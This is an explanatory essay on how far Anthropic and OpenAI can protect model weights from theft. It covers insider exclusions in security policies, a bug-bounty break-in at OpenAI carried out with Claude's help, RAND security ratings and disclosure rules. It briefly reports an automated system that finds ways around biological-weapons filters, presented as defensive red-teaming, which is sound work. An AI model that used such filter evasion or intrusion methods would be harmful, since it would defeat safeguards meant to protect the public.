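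Outside reviewers could check some of these claims. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), which sets out the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a section on external review of its risk reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request such a review, but thezvi points out that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

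### Goals that resemble claims

Readers can easily mistake a developer's plans for statements about its present security. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it hopes and expects that current measures will meet the goal of high protection against most attackers. It then says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Both are sensible, but together they don't commit the company to any result.

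On the same page, Anthropic announces that it has completed a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming" ahead of schedule. This is not evidence of weight security, because the goal had nothing to do with theft. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It compared the system with outside bug hunters on eight questions for each of three generations of filter, or 24 comparisons in total. The system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other, taking one or two days instead of weeks or months. The result is impressive, and the test had a clear opponent and a clear score.

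Anthropic's roadmap shows that the company is far from being able to protect its model weights against states. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had given less attention to physical security. The company also added goals for data-centre security and set July 2027 as the target for a broad programme of improvements.

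A security level that a developer recommends can be mistaken for one it has reached. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the policy's recommendations for the whole industry include RAND's SL4, a level meant to stop most standard operations by states. Anthropic thinks developers should reach SL4 but doesn't claim to have reached it.

### Who counts as an insider

How much Anthropic's claim covers depends heavily on the term "sophisticated insider". In November 2025, people argued publicly about the term on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

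Anthropic's policy at the time included a promise of high protection against several groups, including corporate espionage teams. Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which therefore hold copies of its weights. Habryka reasoned that a corporate espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines if a senior executive at one of these companies approved it, and that a competent team with such access could extract the weights. Anthropic had published a paper on measures that would make this nearly impossible, but Habryka believed that most of them weren't yet standard in data centres. Anthropic was therefore promising protection against attackers it probably couldn't stop.

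Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud environment, but couldn't discuss particular partners. In a brief later response, Clinton said that a May 2025 policy change dealt with the concern.

Anthropic had described that change as a minor revision to a footnote. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". After the change, it excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. The security claim therefore no longer covered an engineer who decided alone to sell the weights.

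Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed with Clinton that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. Karnofsky took "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, and cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support this. Karnofsky thought this was a natural category because people with authorised access pose similar problems wherever they work, and companies already have their own reasons to keep the group small and vetted.

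Habryka replied that everyone he had asked, including people with a security background, took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. On that reading, the exclusion would cover about 50 to 100 people. Habryka thought Karnofsky's reading would make it 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access and expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber those who did, but neither side published a count.

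Applied to these figures, Nevo's calculation about a company's staff gives results that depend heavily on the definition. Suppose each person with access independently has a one in a thousand chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year.

| People in the excluded group | Chance that at least one tries |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented and probably too high for data-centre staff who don't know which machine holds what. An attempt may also fail. But even with the same behaviour and the same policy text, the exclusion can leave out either an unlikely event or a nearly certain one.

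Karnofsky and Habryka then found that they had read the definition differently. The policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a data-centre technician may well have. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the policy used the broader phrase. Habryka had taken the wording to be deliberate, according to the comments on the original page.

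Karnofsky's narrower meaning excludes fewer attackers, so Anthropic would be claiming to stop more of them. These would include a technician who can touch the machines but has no permission to see the weights. Anthropic would need evidence that such a person can't extract the weights. NCC Group's review of Amazon's Nitro system is some evidence for one provider, but it is weaker where the technician can tamper with the hardware.

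The participants also argued about whether anyone would attempt such a theft. Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Max Hodak, debating Habryka on Twitter, said that Microsoft would lose far more by being caught than it could gain and that executives would face prison. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would make an attempt within a year, and cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where executives took a similar risk for a smaller gain.

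Hodak may well be right about motive, but Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams without limiting the promise to teams that were likely to try. If Anthropic relies on the good sense of its partners' executives, it could say so in a sentence, and readers could judge that assumption for themselves. Habryka proposed almost this, preferring an explicit exception for major computing providers, then a different word from "insider", and then at least a clear definition of the term.

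Karnofsky promised to argue for clearer or revised text in the next version. The February 2026 report, published about three months later, still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process the weights, and doesn't specify whether they must work for Anthropic. Readers therefore can't tell even roughly how large the excluded group is.

### The break-in at OpenAI and the December reviews

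In a more direct test of OpenAI's defences, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into the company in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Companies run such programmes to reward outsiders who find and report flaws.

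The attackers' success is also evidence that stronger attackers could break in, since a state service can easily hire three capable people and give them an AI model. But the break-in doesn't show that the researchers could have taken the weights. People in a bug-hunting programme normally stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, and the controls nearest the weights may be much better than the one that failed. A reader filling in the invented developer's form would enter "got in" on the last line and record the later steps of the attack as untested.

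In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but not states. The report came after US officials had revealed that the two companies had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards, which gives foreign governments one more reason to want their models.

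The rating became less precise as other outlets repeated it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) kept "at or just below level three". Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) uses "at or below", which could include level 1, in the article and "below" in its summary. A company that exactly met level 3 would fit the first two descriptions but not the third.

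Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", far below the level they would need to defend against a state like China.

Most of this agrees with what Anthropic had already published. In February it had excluded states that target it, and in August it repeated that it couldn't stop them. The new information is that Anthropic was judged "just below" level 3, since this concerns attackers that a level 3 developer should be able to stop. Anthropic's own exclusions may account for part of the gap. RAND's third tier of attacker includes an insider with few resources but real access, and Anthropic excludes insiders who can reach systems that process the weights. A company could therefore fully meet its ASL-3 claim and still fall short of SL3, which is easy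 to miss because the names are similar.

### How a review differs from a failed attack

A review can cover the methods that a red team has to leave out. Faisal describes RAND's scale as covering every route to the weights, digital or physical. A reviewer can ask how the company vets new employees, who may enter the data centre and which suppliers can change its code, without bribing anyone, breaking in or planting malware. If the reviewer learns that one engineer can copy the weights unobserved, they have found a route that a recruited insider could use but that no lawful red team could have fully tested.

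A reviewer usually sees the defences as the company describes them. Two-person approval may look excellent in a policy document even if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them. A red team would discover this quickly. Reviews are therefore best at finding missing controls, while attacks are better at finding controls that exist but don't work.

In the three-state calculation, a failed attack left a 16.7 percent chance that the system would resist the stronger attacker, and repeating the test couldn't raise that chance above 20 percent. A review can raise it further if its verdict depends on what the stronger attacker could do.

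Suppose that when a state could get in, a well-informed reviewer reports this 90 percent of the time, and that when it could not, the reviewer still reports that it could 20 percent of the time. For a reviewer who has seen very little, suppose the figures are 60 and 50 percent. The chance that the system resists the stronger attacker starts at 16.7 percent and changes as follows.

| Reviewer | If the verdict is "a state could get in" | If the verdict is "a state could not get in" |
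|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 4.3% | 61.5% |
| Poorly informed | 14.3% | 20.0% |

A favourable verdict from a well-informed reviewer raises confidence in the system's security more than a hundred failed attacks under the same restricted rules do. A poorly informed reviewer's verdict changes that confidence little, whether favourable or not. All four inputs to this comparison are invented, and nobody has measured how often reviewers are right about state attacks.

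A reviewer's access matters about as much as the rules of engagement do for a red team. A reviewer who relies on interviews and public documents may miss a strong control that the company keeps secret, or trust a weak one that it advertises. A published rating should list the reviewers' sources, which might include the network itself, internal documents, and staff, or only the company's public statements. It should also include a date and explain which requirements the company failed to meet, because "just below level 3" could mean one missing background check or an unguarded copy of the weights.

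The public learned of the December rating from two unnamed people, without those details. The rating may still be right, and Rosen's judgement and Anthropic's own concessions support it on states. On criminals and insiders, where the rating conflicts with the companies' aims, outsiders have little evidence beyond the reputation of the people quoted.

A review can also identify what stronger security would involve, which an attack rarely does. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that the companies would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures correspond closely to the vectors that red teams leave out. They would also slow the development of new models, and Anthropic built its prototype of an extremely secure workplace partly to measure that slowdown.

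### What developers have to disclose

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that AI companies could do a lot more about security and "should frankly be required to". Requirements could cover defences, testing or the publication of results, but outsiders would learn which attacks a test left out only if companies had to publish the results.

The European Union has gone furthest of the regimes considered here, because its Code of Practice calls for a security goal and continued testing. Setting the goal makes a developer decide which attackers it is trying to stop, which would already improve on a phrase like "industry-leading security". But these duties don't require the developer to publish the methods that its testers couldn't use. A developer could aim to stop criminal syndicates, hire testers who may not use purchased zero-days or bribes,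 and conclude that it had tested the goal. An official would have to ask for the rules of engagement to find out that the testers were more restricted than the attackers.

METR (2025) released an example safety and security framework for a hypothetical developer, with placeholders that let real developers use it as a template. It draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, though METR cautions that it may not fully follow the Code. A template makes companies easier to compare because they answer the same questions in the same order. Filling in a line for excluded attack vectors would take a developer very little work.

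The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets much stricter requirements for the defences themselves, but nobody has to follow it. It could affect disclosure if a government or insurer made it a condition of a contract, because the developer would then have to show somebody how it had tested each requirement.

In the United States, Anthropic (2026) suggests in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 that developers should test their models against four categories of risk and publish a summary of the results. They should also publish a safety framework, a system card (a document describing a model and its tests) with each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic also suggests that following a federal regime shouldn't by itself protect a company from liability under state law.

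Testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from testing whether someone can steal it. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on what its model knows about biology without revealing whether anyone had tried to copy the weights. The regular risk reports are a more promising place for that information. Anthropic's reports disclose which attackers are out of scope, in more detail than a law would probably require, but their February appendix on weight security contained no test whose exclusions a reader could examine.

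Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with deeper access than ordinary reviewers, might help more. Anthropic has committed to using them and to proposing, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support the practice, including who pays the evaluators and how they stay independent. An embedded evaluator could read the rules of engagement, see which methods the testers had to leave out, and compare both with the company's public claim. The public would benefit only if the evaluator were free to publish that comparison.
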